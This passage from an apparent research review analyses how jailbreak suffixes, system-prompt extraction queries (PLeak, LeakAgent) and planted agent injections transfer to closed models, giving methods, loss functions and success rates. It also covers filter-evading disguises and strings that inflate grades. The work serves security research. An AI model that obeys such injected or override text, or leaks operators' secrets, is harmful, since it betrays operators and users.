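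"Better of two" involves a little feedback, because the attacker has to try both strings on GPT-4 to know which is better there. The last row involves more, because the attacker has to read each reply before deciding whether to send the next string. PaLM 2 also had more chances to fail than the other models. Zou and colleagues generated eight PaLM 2 replies to each prompt, with some randomness, and counted a success if any of them was harmful. With four strings, each request could get up to 32 replies.

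Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. This is weak evidence that more varied source models produce better strings, because it compares one string with the better of two others, and strings from the same method vary widely. The string made with Guanaco did worse on GPT-4. Joining the strings raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often replied to the long, jumbled string by asking what the user meant.

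Success also depends on how the request is worded. One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work. The rates in the table are for requests exactly as they appear in AdvBench, so an attacker willing to reword them would do better.

The paper's headline success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are inconsistent: up to 84% in one passage, 87.9% and 53.6% in another, and 86.6% and 46.9% in the table. The figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 are the same throughout. The table is better to cite because it shows which strings and how many requests each rate refers to. GPT-4's rate in the table is below 50% even when success with any of the four strings counts.

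Zou and colleagues also tracked the transfer rate during the four-model search. In the first half of the run, the loss on the source models fell quickly and the transfer rate rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the transfer rate fell. They suggest that the later steps fit the string too closely to the source models.

An attacker can't easily tell when to stop optimizing, because the loss doesn't show when the string is becoming less useful on the target. For the table, Zou and colleagues used the string with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have given higher rates. *TAO-Attack* also compares methods after a fixed 500 steps. When one method transfers better than another in such a test, part of the difference may arise because 500 steps is closer to that method's best stopping point.

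### Strings that suppress refusal (2025)

Huang and colleagues changed what the search aims for. Earlier evidence suggested that a model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text. To find this direction, they average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones and take the difference, r. When the activations point strongly along r, the model is likely to refuse. Their method, IRIS, penalizes strings that leave such activations in place:

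L(s) = −(1 − β) log P(y\* | x, s) + β Σ (r · h)²

The first term is GCG's loss. The sum runs over the activations h at the last input token in every layer. The best version used β = 0.75. IRIS also replaces the stock opening with text that the source model writes when researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations, so y\* is something this model would naturally write.

Huang and colleagues combined IRIS with GCG and with AutoDAN, which repeatedly mixes and edits a jailbreak prompt that a person wrote. They searched on Llama-3 for one string for each of 50 requests. They then picked the string that worked on the most of these requests and sent it once with each of 50 new requests. They judged the replies with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

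| Search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% |

Huang and colleagues report the 76% for GPT-4o in their abstract without mentioning that it comes from the version with a hand-written start. The fully automatic search got 22%. The new objective seems to help, since it added 20 percentage points to both methods on GPT-4o, but plain AutoDAN already accounts for most of the 76%. With only 50 requests, the true rate for the string that scored 76% could be from about 62% to 87%.

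The same version overcame refusals on 66% of requests to o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, compared with 28% for plain AutoDAN. The rates were 54% on o1-mini and 48% on o1-preview, both older reasoning models, though a filter seems to have rejected some prompts before they reached the o1 models. Counting a request as a success if any of the 50 strings worked raised the o3-mini rate to 78%. Counting this way did not help GCG on GPT-4o, where its 50 strings together still succeeded on only 2% of requests.

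Huang and colleagues then tried the same strings on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests with its own judge. The success rate for a single string dropped from 76% to 56% on GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4. Because the requests and the judge changed together, we can't tell which caused the drop. The rates fell this much even though the method and target models stayed the same, so comparing rates from different papers can be misleading.

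### A better string for an old model (March 2026)

*TAO-Attack* deals with replies that start by agreeing and then refuse. Its loss has two stages. In the first, the search rewards the agreeable opening and penalizes a typical refusal q that might follow it:

L₁(s) = −log P(y\* | x, s) + α log P(q | x, s, y\*)

Once the model produces the opening, the search replaces q with the text the model currently writes after it. This discourages replies that look like compliance but contain nothing harmful.

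To test transfer, the researchers optimized one string on Vicuna-7B with 25 requests and 500 steps, and did the same with plain GCG. They checked the replies for stock refusals, had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether the replies were harmful, and then had people confirm the result.

| String | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
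| New method | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The improvement on GPT-3.5 Turbo is large, but the others may be due to chance. Every figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a test set of 50 requests, so 8% on GPT-4 Turbo would be four successes. If the two strings were equally effective, all four successes would still come from the new one about one time in sixteen. The test also included the 25 requests used in the search, which would be half of a 50-request set, so the rates on new requests may be lower.

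The GCG row can be compared with the results of Zou and colleagues because the set-ups are similar. Both teams used Vicuna, 25 requests and 500 steps. Their rates on GPT-3.5 were close, at 34.3% in 2023 and 30% in 2026, although the later team used only the smaller Vicuna. But the rate fell from 34.5% on GPT-4 in 2023 to zero on its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, in 2026. The similar results on GPT-3.5 make it less likely that the search or the judging explains this difference. However, a single string is weak evidence, and Nurlanov and colleagues measured 19.5% for GCG on GPT-4 Turbo.

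### Two very different results on GPT-5 (May 2026)

Lian and colleagues also objected to the usual search because it aims for one fixed opening, when many differently worded replies would serve the attacker equally well. Their Semantic Representation Attack (SRA) accepts any reply with the harmful meaning. It extends the request bit by bit and keeps only additions to which the model assigns a high probability in context, so the result reads like ordinary text. A stronger version, SRA+, always uses Vicuna-7B for the search and can add several tokens in each step.

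The study compared these strings with older attacks on two closed models. It filtered out stock refusals, then used a classifier trained for HarmBench to judge the remaining replies.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 16.33% | 0% |
| GCG, transferred | 31.33% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.33% | 0% |
| SRA | 44.33% | 1.67% |
| SRA+ | 46.67% | 18.67% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 requests. If so, GCG succeeded on none of them against GPT-5, which implies a true success rate below about 1% for these strings, while SRA+ succeeded on 56. The difference is clear, but the 18.67% for SRA+ is probably a little too high because Lian and colleagues reported the best of four settings. Adding up to one, two, four or eight tokens at a time gave success rates of 1.67%, 16.67%, 18.67% and 16.00% on GPT-5. An attacker could not have known which setting was best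 without testing on GPT-5, although any of the settings above one token would have done almost as well. The search can also return several strings for one request, and it is unclear how many of them were tried on GPT-5.

The test measured GPT-5 together with a content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform. Lian and colleagues report that the model often began a harmful answer before the filter blocked it, but according to the error message they quote, the prompt triggered the filter. In those cases GPT-5 may never have written anything, and the failures may reflect the filter more than the model.

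Lian and colleagues also present a mathematical guarantee that fluent strings transfer, but it holds for every pair of models, even if one complies with everything and the other refuses everything. They prove that for a string with perplexity below a limit τ, the source and target models' probabilities of giving the harmful reply differ by at most ε(τ) + δ. They define δ as the largest difference between the two models on natural text, and ε(τ) as the further difference that appears when the limit admits less natural text. The sum is therefore just the largest difference between the models on any text within the limit, so the case for fluent strings has to rest on the experiments.

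GPT-5 looks far more vulnerable in a test from the same month. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that evolves whole imitation conversations instead of short strings. They took the 40 attacks that had produced the most harmful replies and sent them unchanged to closed models. A language model scored the replies for harm from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

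| Closed model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

These rates cover only attacks that had already worked as well as possible on the source model. The search started from 50 requests. If each of the 40 attacks belongs to a different request and the other ten requests count as failures, the rate on GPT-5 falls from 70% to 56%, which is still three times the rate of SRA+.

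Several differences between the two tests could explain the gap between 18.67% and 70%. The source models differ greatly in size and age, and gpt-oss-120b comes from the same company as GPT-5. The requests, the judges and possibly the filters were also different. A conversation gives the attacker much more room than a short addition to the request. The two tests therefore can't show which difference mattered most. But the 0% success rates of older attacks on GPT-5 didn't mean that it was safe from transferred attacks in general.

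The gap between companies is easier to interpret because every model received the same 40 attacks. Twenty-eight worked on GPT-5 and seven on Claude Opus 4.7, a difference too large to be luck. The gap might be smaller for attacks evolved on a model more like Claude.

### A hundred strings per request (November 2026)

Rajput and Subramanyam started with 1,686 strings that GCG had already found, taken from a public dataset that other researchers had made using small versions of Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The dataset includes a harmfulness score for each string, so they could filter by how well the strings had worked. They then trained a small neural network, called a variational autoencoder, to compress each string into a set of numbers and rebuild it. Feeding random numbers into the half that rebuilds strings produces new ones that resemble the originals. Generating a hundred strings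 this way took about 0.04 seconds, compared with about six minutes for one GCG search.

The network generates strings without seeing the request. Rajput and Subramanyam sampled 100 strings for each of 100 requests and counted a request as broken if the safety filter gpt-oss-safeguard-20b classified any reply as harmful. The strings broke 99% of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o. An earlier generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, broke 98% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. Its GPT-4o rate was 22% when its training strings also came from Vicuna and Guanaco.

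A single string would probably do much worse. Breaking 45 requests takes only 45 successes in 10,000 attempts, or 0.45%. The true success rate could be higher, since several strings may have worked on the same request, but the results on Llama-2-13B suggest that most of the strings are weak. The 45% from many strings is therefore not directly comparable to the 76% that Huang and colleagues got on GPT-4o with one string.

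A closer comparison is with their 50 GCG strings from Llama-3, which together broke 2% of requests on GPT-4o. Doubling the number of tries is unlikely to explain the rise to 45%. The choice of examples probably helped, because the network learned from strings that had succeeded on a source model, while most of the Llama-3 strings had failed on theirs. Using three families of source model may also have helped. Rajput and Subramanyam credit this variety, but about three quarters of their strings came from one model, and they leave the effect of the mixture to future work.

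Four researchers also rated replies that the automated judge had marked as successes. On a five-point scale, replies from the new method averaged 4.26 for harmfulness and 4.62 for relevance to the request, compared with 3.79 and 3.62 for AmpleGCG-Plus. Two attacks with the same success rate may therefore differ in how useful their replies are to the attacker, though this sample covered only 20 requests.

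### Has transfer declined?

The table below lists the main results in order of publication. Rates from the same paper are comparable if the requests, judge and number of tries are the same.

| Paper and attack | Source model | Target | Tries per request | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, GCG | Vicuna | GPT-4 | 1, better of two strings | Attempt to comply | 34.5% |
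| Zou and colleagues, GCG | Vicuna, Guanaco | GPT-4 | Up to 4 | Attempt to comply | 46.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, GCG | Llama-3 | GPT-4o | 1 | Llama Guard 2 | 2% |
| Huang and colleagues, AutoDAN with IRIS | Llama-3 | GPT-4o | 1 | Llama Guard 2 | 76% |
| Huang and colleagues, AutoDAN with IRIS | Llama-3 | o3-mini | 1 | Llama Guard 2 | 66% |
| *TAO-Attack*, GCG | Vicuna | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | Phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, people | 0% |
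| *TAO-Attack*, new method | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | Phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, people | 82% |
| *TAO-Attack*, new method | Vicuna | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | Phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, people | 8% |
| Lian and colleagues, GCG | Open-weight models | GPT-5 | Unclear | Phrases, HarmBench classifier | 0% |
| Lian and colleagues, SRA+ | Vicuna | GPT-5 | Unclear | Phrases, HarmBench classifier | 18.67% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, conversations | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 1, only the best attacks on the source | Harm score of 4 or 5 | 70% |
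| Rajput and Subramanyam, generated strings | Gemma-2, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 45% |

Most comparisons between papers are unreliable. The closest to an exception is GCG on Vicuna in 2023 and 2026, where the set-ups were similar and the results on GPT-3.5 nearly matched. The last column is not reliable evidence of a trend over time or a ranking of the attacks.

Attack strings made with the same method have transferred less well to newer OpenAI models. The best evidence comes from Lian and colleagues, who tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with the same requests and judge. Every attack they tried did worse on GPT-5, and GCG's success rate fell from 31.33% to zero. The decline wasn't steady. In three of the four searches that Huang and colleagues compared, GPT-4o was easier to break than the older GPT-4. GCG also sometimes worked on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released almost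 two years after the method appeared.

The success rate of the best available attack has not clearly declined. Methods newer than the 2023 one achieved high rates on GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5, partly by no longer relying on a short string that a program finds from scratch and the attacker sends once. The highest rates came from attacks that used a hand-written starting prompt or a whole conversation, and the generated strings needed up to a hundred tries. Among short strings found by a fully automatic search, the best result on GPT-5 is SRA+'s 18.67%. This is lower than GCG's 34.5% on GPT-4 in 2023, but the two tests used different requests and judges, so the difference is weak evidence that such strings have become less effective in general.

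The newest closed models in these tests are Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Rajput and Subramanyam (November 2026) still used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. The rates vary so much between models that none of these rates is a reliable estimate for the models people use now.

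## Transfer of strings against an operator's rules and secrets

The transfer rates given so far measure how often strings get past a model's refusals. A string that does this may not break an operator's rule. The attacker usually can't see the system prompt that contains the rule, so they can't optimize a string against the real one. Researchers have studied attacks on operators' rules much less than attacks on refusals. In several tests they attacked only the source model, and in tests on closed models they mostly tried to get a copy of the system prompt.

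### Breaking rules on the source model

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called RuLES, which has 14 scenarios and 19 rules. Nine of the rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing a secret key, and ten are duties, such as giving a set reply when the user says a certain word. A short program checks each reply by comparing text, so no person or model has to judge it. The program may miss some leaks because its check for prohibitions requires exact spelling, including capitals. For example, if the password is "Open Sesame" and the model writes "open sesame", the program records no violation.

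The researchers ran GCG on three small open-weight models with Zou and colleagues' settings. They searched for one string per rule on each model, changing the secret key and similar details at every step so that the string couldn't depend on them. They added each string to a plain request to break the rule and tried it with 15 new sets of details. The table shows how often the model followed the rule.

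| Model | Prohibitions, no string | Prohibitions, with string | Duties, no string | Duties, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.6% | 17.0% | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.5% | 14.1% | 14.7% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.7% | 19.3% | 20.7% | 15.3% |

The strings were much better at breaking prohibitions than duties. On Vicuna, they broke about 76% of the prohibitions that the model would otherwise have kept, but only 36% of the duties. The choice of target text may explain the difference. For a prohibition, the search targeted the forbidden output itself, such as the key. For a duty, it targeted the model's agreement to a changed rule, which the model then had to follow when the next message came.

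The models were also poor at following rules without any attack. Llama-2 broke the prohibitions on 61.5% of plain requests but kept 82% of them in the main RuLES test, which puts unrelated conversation before a similar request, so the baseline evidently depends a lot on the set-up. The percentages rest on only nine prohibition strings per model, each tried 15 times, so they are weak evidence of how much strings vary.

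Mu, Chen and colleagues tested the strings only on the source model, so the drop from 69.6% to 17.0% shows that GCG can find rule-breaking strings, but not that they transfer. Transfer rates measured for refusals may not apply here, because a model that is good at refusing harmful requests may be bad at keeping an operator's rules. In the same study, the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which has had safety training, scored 4.33 out of 10 on RuLES, while the version without that training scored 6.11.

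Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) had less success with GCG in *Logicbreaks*. They wrote 15 system prompts with rules that safety training was unlikely to cover, such as one telling the model to say it only knows about regular potatoes when asked about sweet potatoes. They ran GCG on five of these and found no working string for four. A plain sentence telling the model to forget its earlier instructions and answer the question worked on every example.

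The same researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to list what a Minecraft player can make from a set of recipes. GCG always succeeded in making it state one particular recipe that doesn't exist. Making the model skip one recipe and apply the others correctly worked for only 11% to 29% of the recipes tested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the skipping strings had to work on several prompts and the others on only one. Still, one would expect GCG to be better at making a model say a certain sentence than at making it carry on as normal except for one rule, because the method aims at a fixed piece of text.

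The search needs a target text, but an attacker who wants the shop's discount code doesn't know the code.

### Making an application copy out its instructions

PLeak, a method by Hui and colleagues, solves this problem with stand-in prompts. The attacker collects public or invented system prompts, gives each one to an open-weight model, and searches for a single query that makes the model repeat whichever prompt it was given. The attacker knows these prompts, so each can serve as its own target text. If the query works on enough of them, it may also work on a prompt the attacker has never seen.

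Let p be a stand-in prompt with tokens p₁ to pₙ, and let q be the query. The loss is

L(q) = −Σₚ (1/n) Σᵢ log P(pᵢ | p, q, p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one prompt, and the outer sum runs over all prompts. Dividing by n stops long prompts from dominating the total. This is the GCG loss for many requests, with the target "Sure, here is" replaced by the system prompt.

A whole prompt is a much longer target than an agreeable opening, and Hui and colleagues found that searching for a query that elicits all of it at once worked badly. PLeak lengthens the target in steps. With a step size of 30, it first searches for a query that makes the model repeat the first 30 tokens of each prompt. Starting from that query, it then targets the first 60 tokens, then 90, and so on. The early tokens matter most, because a model that has begun to copy a text tends to continue. Within each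 stage, the search works much like GCG's. The queries are 8 to 16 tokens long by default, and a search takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

Increasing the number of stand-in prompts used to optimize the query from two to eight raised exact recovery of new prompts on Llama-2 from 40% to 73%. The type of prompt also matters, since queries optimized on bare instructions recovered as little as 23% of the prompts that also contained worked examples, even though the model was the same.

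PLeak has two more parts, which come into play when the attacker sends the query to a real application:

- **Comparing replies.** The attacker sends several queries, looks for sentences that match between any two replies, and keeps the longest matching text. A passage that two different queries both produce is more likely to be the real system prompt than something the model made up.
- **Disguising the copy.** The query also asks the model to put a symbol in front of each sentence. This can defeat a filter that looks for exact sentences from the system prompt, and the attacker simply deletes the symbols afterwards.

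The table gives the results on the 50 Poe applications. The middle column counts replies that contained the whole system prompt, possibly with other text around it.

| Attack | Whole prompt somewhere in the result | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two sets of hand-written queries | 24% | 20% |
| GCG, adapted to leaking | 10% | 8% |
| AutoDAN, adapted to leaking | 26% | 18% |
| PLeak, one query | 60% | 42% |
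| PLeak, four queries combined | 72% | 68% |

A single PLeak query recovered 42% of the prompts exactly, more than twice the rate of any other attack, even though the other attacks counted as successful if any one of their queries worked.

It is less clear that the optimization explains PLeak's success. Hui and colleagues estimate that the disguise, a request for a symbol before each sentence, added about 50 percentage points to the share of applications from which PLeak recovered the whole prompt. Without it, that share would have been roughly 22%, about the same as for the hand-written queries. The other attacks apparently had no such disguise, because when the researchers added a filter that removed exact sentences, those attacks recovered no prompts exactly, while PLeak still recovered 30%. A hand-written query could include the same request, but that comparison is missing. The four optimized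 queries are also mostly readable English and openly ask for the instructions, so they may have worked on other models partly as ordinary requests.

We also don't know how often these queries succeeded on closed models. Developers on Poe could build on closed models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, or on Llama 2, the source model. The result would involve no transfer only if all 34 applications that leaked their exact prompts ran on Llama 2. That seems unlikely, but the success rate on the closed models could be well below 68%, or above it.

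When both models were known, the researchers measured transfer only between open-weight models. A query optimized on Llama-2 recovered the exact prompt from GPT-J 90% of the time, from OPT 100% and from Falcon 93%. GPT-J and OPT are older models without chat training, and may be unusually likely to repeat any text in their input. Queries optimized on these three models recovered the whole prompt from Llama-2 79% to 93% of the time.

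One offline test comes closer to the shop's situation, in which the system prompt explicitly orders secrecy. Even when the system prompt included an instruction to ignore attempts to leak it, PLeak recovered the whole prompt, including that instruction, 91% of the time. Putting the system prompt in quotation marks cut the rate to 49%, perhaps because the stand-in prompts had no quotation marks. The test didn't use closed models, so it doesn't show whether the Poe applications would have kept a secret if told to.

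### The same attack on newer models

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LeakAgent*, tested 12 popular applications in the GPT Store, where developers publish assistants. This avoided the uncertainty about models, because these assistants run on OpenAI's models. They compared PLeak with hand-written queries and with three methods whose attacks were developed against GPT-4o. PromptFuzz repeatedly rewrites existing attacks, ReAct-Leak has a language model revise its own attempts, and LeakAgent uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks.

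| Attack | Model used for the search | Applications leaked |
|---|---|---|
| PLeak | Llama-3.1-8B | 16% |
| Hand-written | None | 75% |
| PromptFuzz | GPT-4o | 83% |
| ReAct-Leak | GPT-4o | 91% |
| LeakAgent | GPT-4o | 100% |

Only the PLeak row measures transfer from an open-weight model to closed ones. PLeak's strings succeeded on two of the 12 applications, while hand-written queries succeeded on nine. LeakAgent's perfect score reflects a different kind of transfer, because its strings came from a search on GPT-4o, a closed model from the company whose models run the applications.

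These rates are also based on a looser standard than the ones for Poe. The real system prompts were secret, so Nie and colleagues asked people outside the team to judge whether the extracted text was related to the application. Plausible instructions that the model had invented could therefore have counted as a successful extraction.

PLeak's low score doesn't show that working strings fail to transfer to GPT-4o, because its strings hardly worked on Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were made for. Nie and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the real prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, PLeak's strings averaged 0.08, compared with 0.57 for hand-written queries. Huang and colleagues had the same trouble with refusal-breaking strings from GCG on Llama-3. Newer models may be harder to search with gradients, or the method may have needed new settings that researchers testing a rival's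 work had less reason to look for.

A separate test in LeakAgent, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source, gives better evidence on transfer. LeakAgent trains a second open-weight model, Llama-3-8B, to write the attacks. The reward depends on how many words of the reply would need to change to turn it into the real system prompt, so a partial leak gets partial credit. The method also picks the first few tokens of each attack more randomly than the rest, and adds a bonus for successful attacks that differ from earlier ones. It needs only the target's replies, not its gradients.

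When Nie and colleagues moved LeakAgent's strings from Llama-3.1-8B to closed models, the similarity score fell by 26.4% on GPT-4o and 5.6% on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The average falls for the three automated methods compared were 37.7% and 28.7%, respectively. The strings therefore kept most of their effect, but the researchers conclude that none of the methods transfers well from open to closed models. Strings optimized on closed models lost only 14.1% on average when moved to open ones.

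These scores somewhat overstate how well a real attacker would do. For each system prompt, the researchers collected repeated replies and kept the one most similar to the real prompt. An attacker who doesn't have the real prompt can't choose that way, and would need something like PLeak's comparison of replies. Hui and colleagues also mention checking a stolen prompt by building a copy of the application with it and seeing whether the copy behaves like the original.

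### Other rules

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, tested attacks on a wider range of rules than the one against copying out the system prompt. In four of their seven tasks, the system prompt restricts what the model may say. One tells the model to act as a chatbot from 1950 and avoid later events, and the attacker asks about the first moon landing. The others protect a secret key, protect a user's date of birth, or tell a chemistry tutor not to discuss medications. The remaining three tasks are less clearly about rules. Their system prompts tell the model to follow the user's instructions about a document, and the attack, which arrives in the user's message, asks for something like a false answer or an extra sentence.

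Their method starts from attacks that people wrote for an online game. The researchers cut these into beginnings, middles and ends, recombined them and ran 20,000 examples on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. For each one they recorded the model's activations, x, and whether the attack worked. They then trained a small classifier on these records. If f₀(x) and f₁(x) are its scores for failure and success, the energy of an attack is

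E(x) = −log(exp f₀(x) + exp f₁(x))

The search picks a word at random and replaces it with one that BERT, an older language model, predicts for that position. It always accepts the change if the new text has low enough energy, after correcting for how likely BERT was to predict each word. Otherwise it accepts the change only sometimes, which helps it escape dead ends. The attacker sends the version with the lowest energy to the target without any feedback.

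The formula adds the scores for success and failure together, so low energy does not guarantee a successful attack. But when Li and colleagues grouped their starting prompts by success rate, the groups that succeeded more often had lower average energy, with a correlation of −0.98.

The main test covered five of the tasks, two of them without a clear prohibition. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B (source) | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini (closed) |
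|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written by experts | 73.4% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Starting prompts, before the search | 58.0% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| GCG | 58.7% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| AutoDAN | 37.9% | 30.0% | 22.1% |
| New method | 71.6% | 44.0% | 23.2% |

The GCG row is the most direct test here of the original method against system prompts on a closed model. The strings worked well on the source model but almost never on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers made 30 strings for each of the five tasks, so 0.7% would be one success in 150. However, they used only one source model and optimized each string for a single task, which is not how Zou and colleagues got their best transfer.

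The new method's search raised the success rate on Qwen from 58.0% to 71.6%, but on GPT-4o-mini the resulting prompts did no better than the ones it started from. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract is an average over five models, which include the source model and only one closed model, GPT-4o-mini.

The search did seem to help on the two tasks that Li and colleagues had kept out of training, where the starting prompts worked on GPT-4o-mini 20.0% of the time and the new ones 33.75%. But the expert prompts that had failed completely on the first five tasks also reached 31.7% on these two. With so few tasks, one easy task can change the whole result, so a single success rate for "breaking system prompts" doesn't mean much.

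An operator's instructions can also fail in automated grading, where the operator gives the model a marking guide and a student adds a string to the end of an essay to get a better grade. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, targeted the model's activations. They could not target an agreeable opening to the grader's reply, because the student doesn't know how the reply is laid out.

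They had Llama-3.1-8B grade about 1,500 essays for each of two assignments and recorded its activations in a middle layer. From these they could predict the final grade before the model had written a word, with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. The prediction for the highest grade depends on a set of weights, w, which turned out to be much the same for different essay questions and different wordings of the grading instructions. They averaged these weights and used GCG to find a string that makes the activations h point along them:

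L(s) = −w · h(s)

Yamamura and Ganguli ran the search ten times, for 1,000 steps each, and then deleted any tokens that didn't help. They report that the strings also worked on other models, including Google's closed model Gemini. Much of the effect came from one word. They traced this word's effect to the templates that developers commonly use to format conversations when training chat models. A small change to the template greatly weakened it. If several companies train on similar templates, a string could transfer because of the shared format, even between models that are otherwise quite different.

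### Why secrecy may be easier to attack than other rules

All the successful attacks on live applications made the model leak secrets. Secrecy rules may be easier to break with transferred strings than other rules are, but this is an inference, because no one has compared them using the same search, source model and target.

The main reason to expect strings that extract system prompts to transfer is that the attacker's goal is always the same: to make the model repeat the text above the user's message, whatever the product does. The attacker can therefore optimize a string on any collection of system prompts, and PLeak's results improved as the collection grew. By contrast, a string that makes a maths tutor give away solutions has to produce a different output for each problem and may be useless on a travel assistant. To optimize it, the attacker would need to guess how the tutor's rule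 is worded and write many versions of it. A second reason to expect extraction strings to transfer is that every language model can copy text, and the system prompt is already in its input.

However, PLeak's strings leaked the instructions of only two of the 12 GPT Store applications. A goal that all products share is also easier for a provider to train against, since the provider can use the same stand-in prompts as the attacker. The Poe applications may not have been told to keep their instructions secret, so an application that has been told to might be harder to attack.

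The closed models named in these tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all date from 2024. There appears to be no published test of whether strings optimized on an open-weight model can break an operator's rules on closed models released in 2026. Guo and colleagues did test newer OpenAI models on conflicts between system prompts and users, but their automated attacker practised on a version of OpenAI's own model. If the shop's assistant ran on a current model, the success rate of a transferred string against it would therefore be unknown.

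## Transfer of strings planted in the data that agents read

Recent closed models have had more testing against indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants the string in something that an agent reads. It also tests more cleanly whether a model respects the priority of its instructions, because the planted text arrives as tool output, which has the lowest priority. The planted request is often harmless in itself, such as sending an email, and the agent would carry it out if the user asked. An agent that obeys has therefore treated an outsider's request as if it came from the user, whatever its safety training covers. Evaluators can also score the test by checking whether the agent sent the email, without judging the wording of a reply.

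Most of these studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel-booking service and the chat program Slack. Each test pairs a user's task, such as finding out who else is coming to an event, with an injection task, which the attacker wants done. The attacker's text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. *Learning to Inject* counts 949 of these pairs.

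A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the agent may have been unable to do the attacker's task at all. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) gave agents AgentDojo's injection tasks as if the user had asked for them. GPT-4o completed only 63% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. An agent may also stop to ask a question. Hofer and colleagues often saw GPT-5 reply that it needed more details, and the attack then fails because nobody in the benchmark answers.

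### Nonsense strings from a small model

Hofer and colleagues also ran the most direct test of transfer from an open-weight model. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Each string consisted of the attacker's instruction in plain English, with 15 optimized tokens before it and 15 after. They optimized the tokens to make the agent promise to do the task, with a reply such as "I will delete all files in the directory". In a small comparison, these strings worked about 13% of the time, against 5% for strings optimized to produce the exact command that the agent would have to issue.

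They optimized each single-task string for one pair of tasks, and each universal string, which has to work with any instruction in the middle, on 18 pairs together. For the transfer test, they chose 20 task pairs on which the search had succeeded and sent the strings unchanged to seven other models. With four searches per pair and six runs per string, each rate is based on up to 480 runs.

| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
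|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The strings kept between a third and three quarters of their success rate on the larger Qwen models, but lost nearly all of it on the closed models. A failed search could explain some of the low rates on refusals, but it can't explain this loss, because every string tested had worked on the source model at least once.

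That selection also makes the rates higher than an attacker should expect. Across all 80 task pairs in the study, single-task GCG strings succeeded only 23.0% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself.

The rates are less precise than 480 runs would suggest, because six runs with the same string tend to succeed or fail together. The universal rates seem to come from only four strings, one from each search, so a single lucky string could account for most of the 7.7% on Gemini. There is also no figure for how often the larger Qwen models obey the attacker's instruction without the optimized tokens around it. Qwen3-4B did so about 11% of the time, so part of the apparent transfer within the Qwen family may not be due to the optimized tokens. This is less of a concern for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where bare instructions worked on only 0.5% of AgentDojo's pairs in *Learning to Inject*.

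Hofer and colleagues used only one source model. They note that optimizing on several at once might improve transfer, as it seemed to for Zou and colleagues. Better gradients probably wouldn't help much, since random token proposals succeeded in about 33% of attempts on the Slack and office tasks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 25% for gradient-based ones.

### What works on GPT-5 when the attacker can query it

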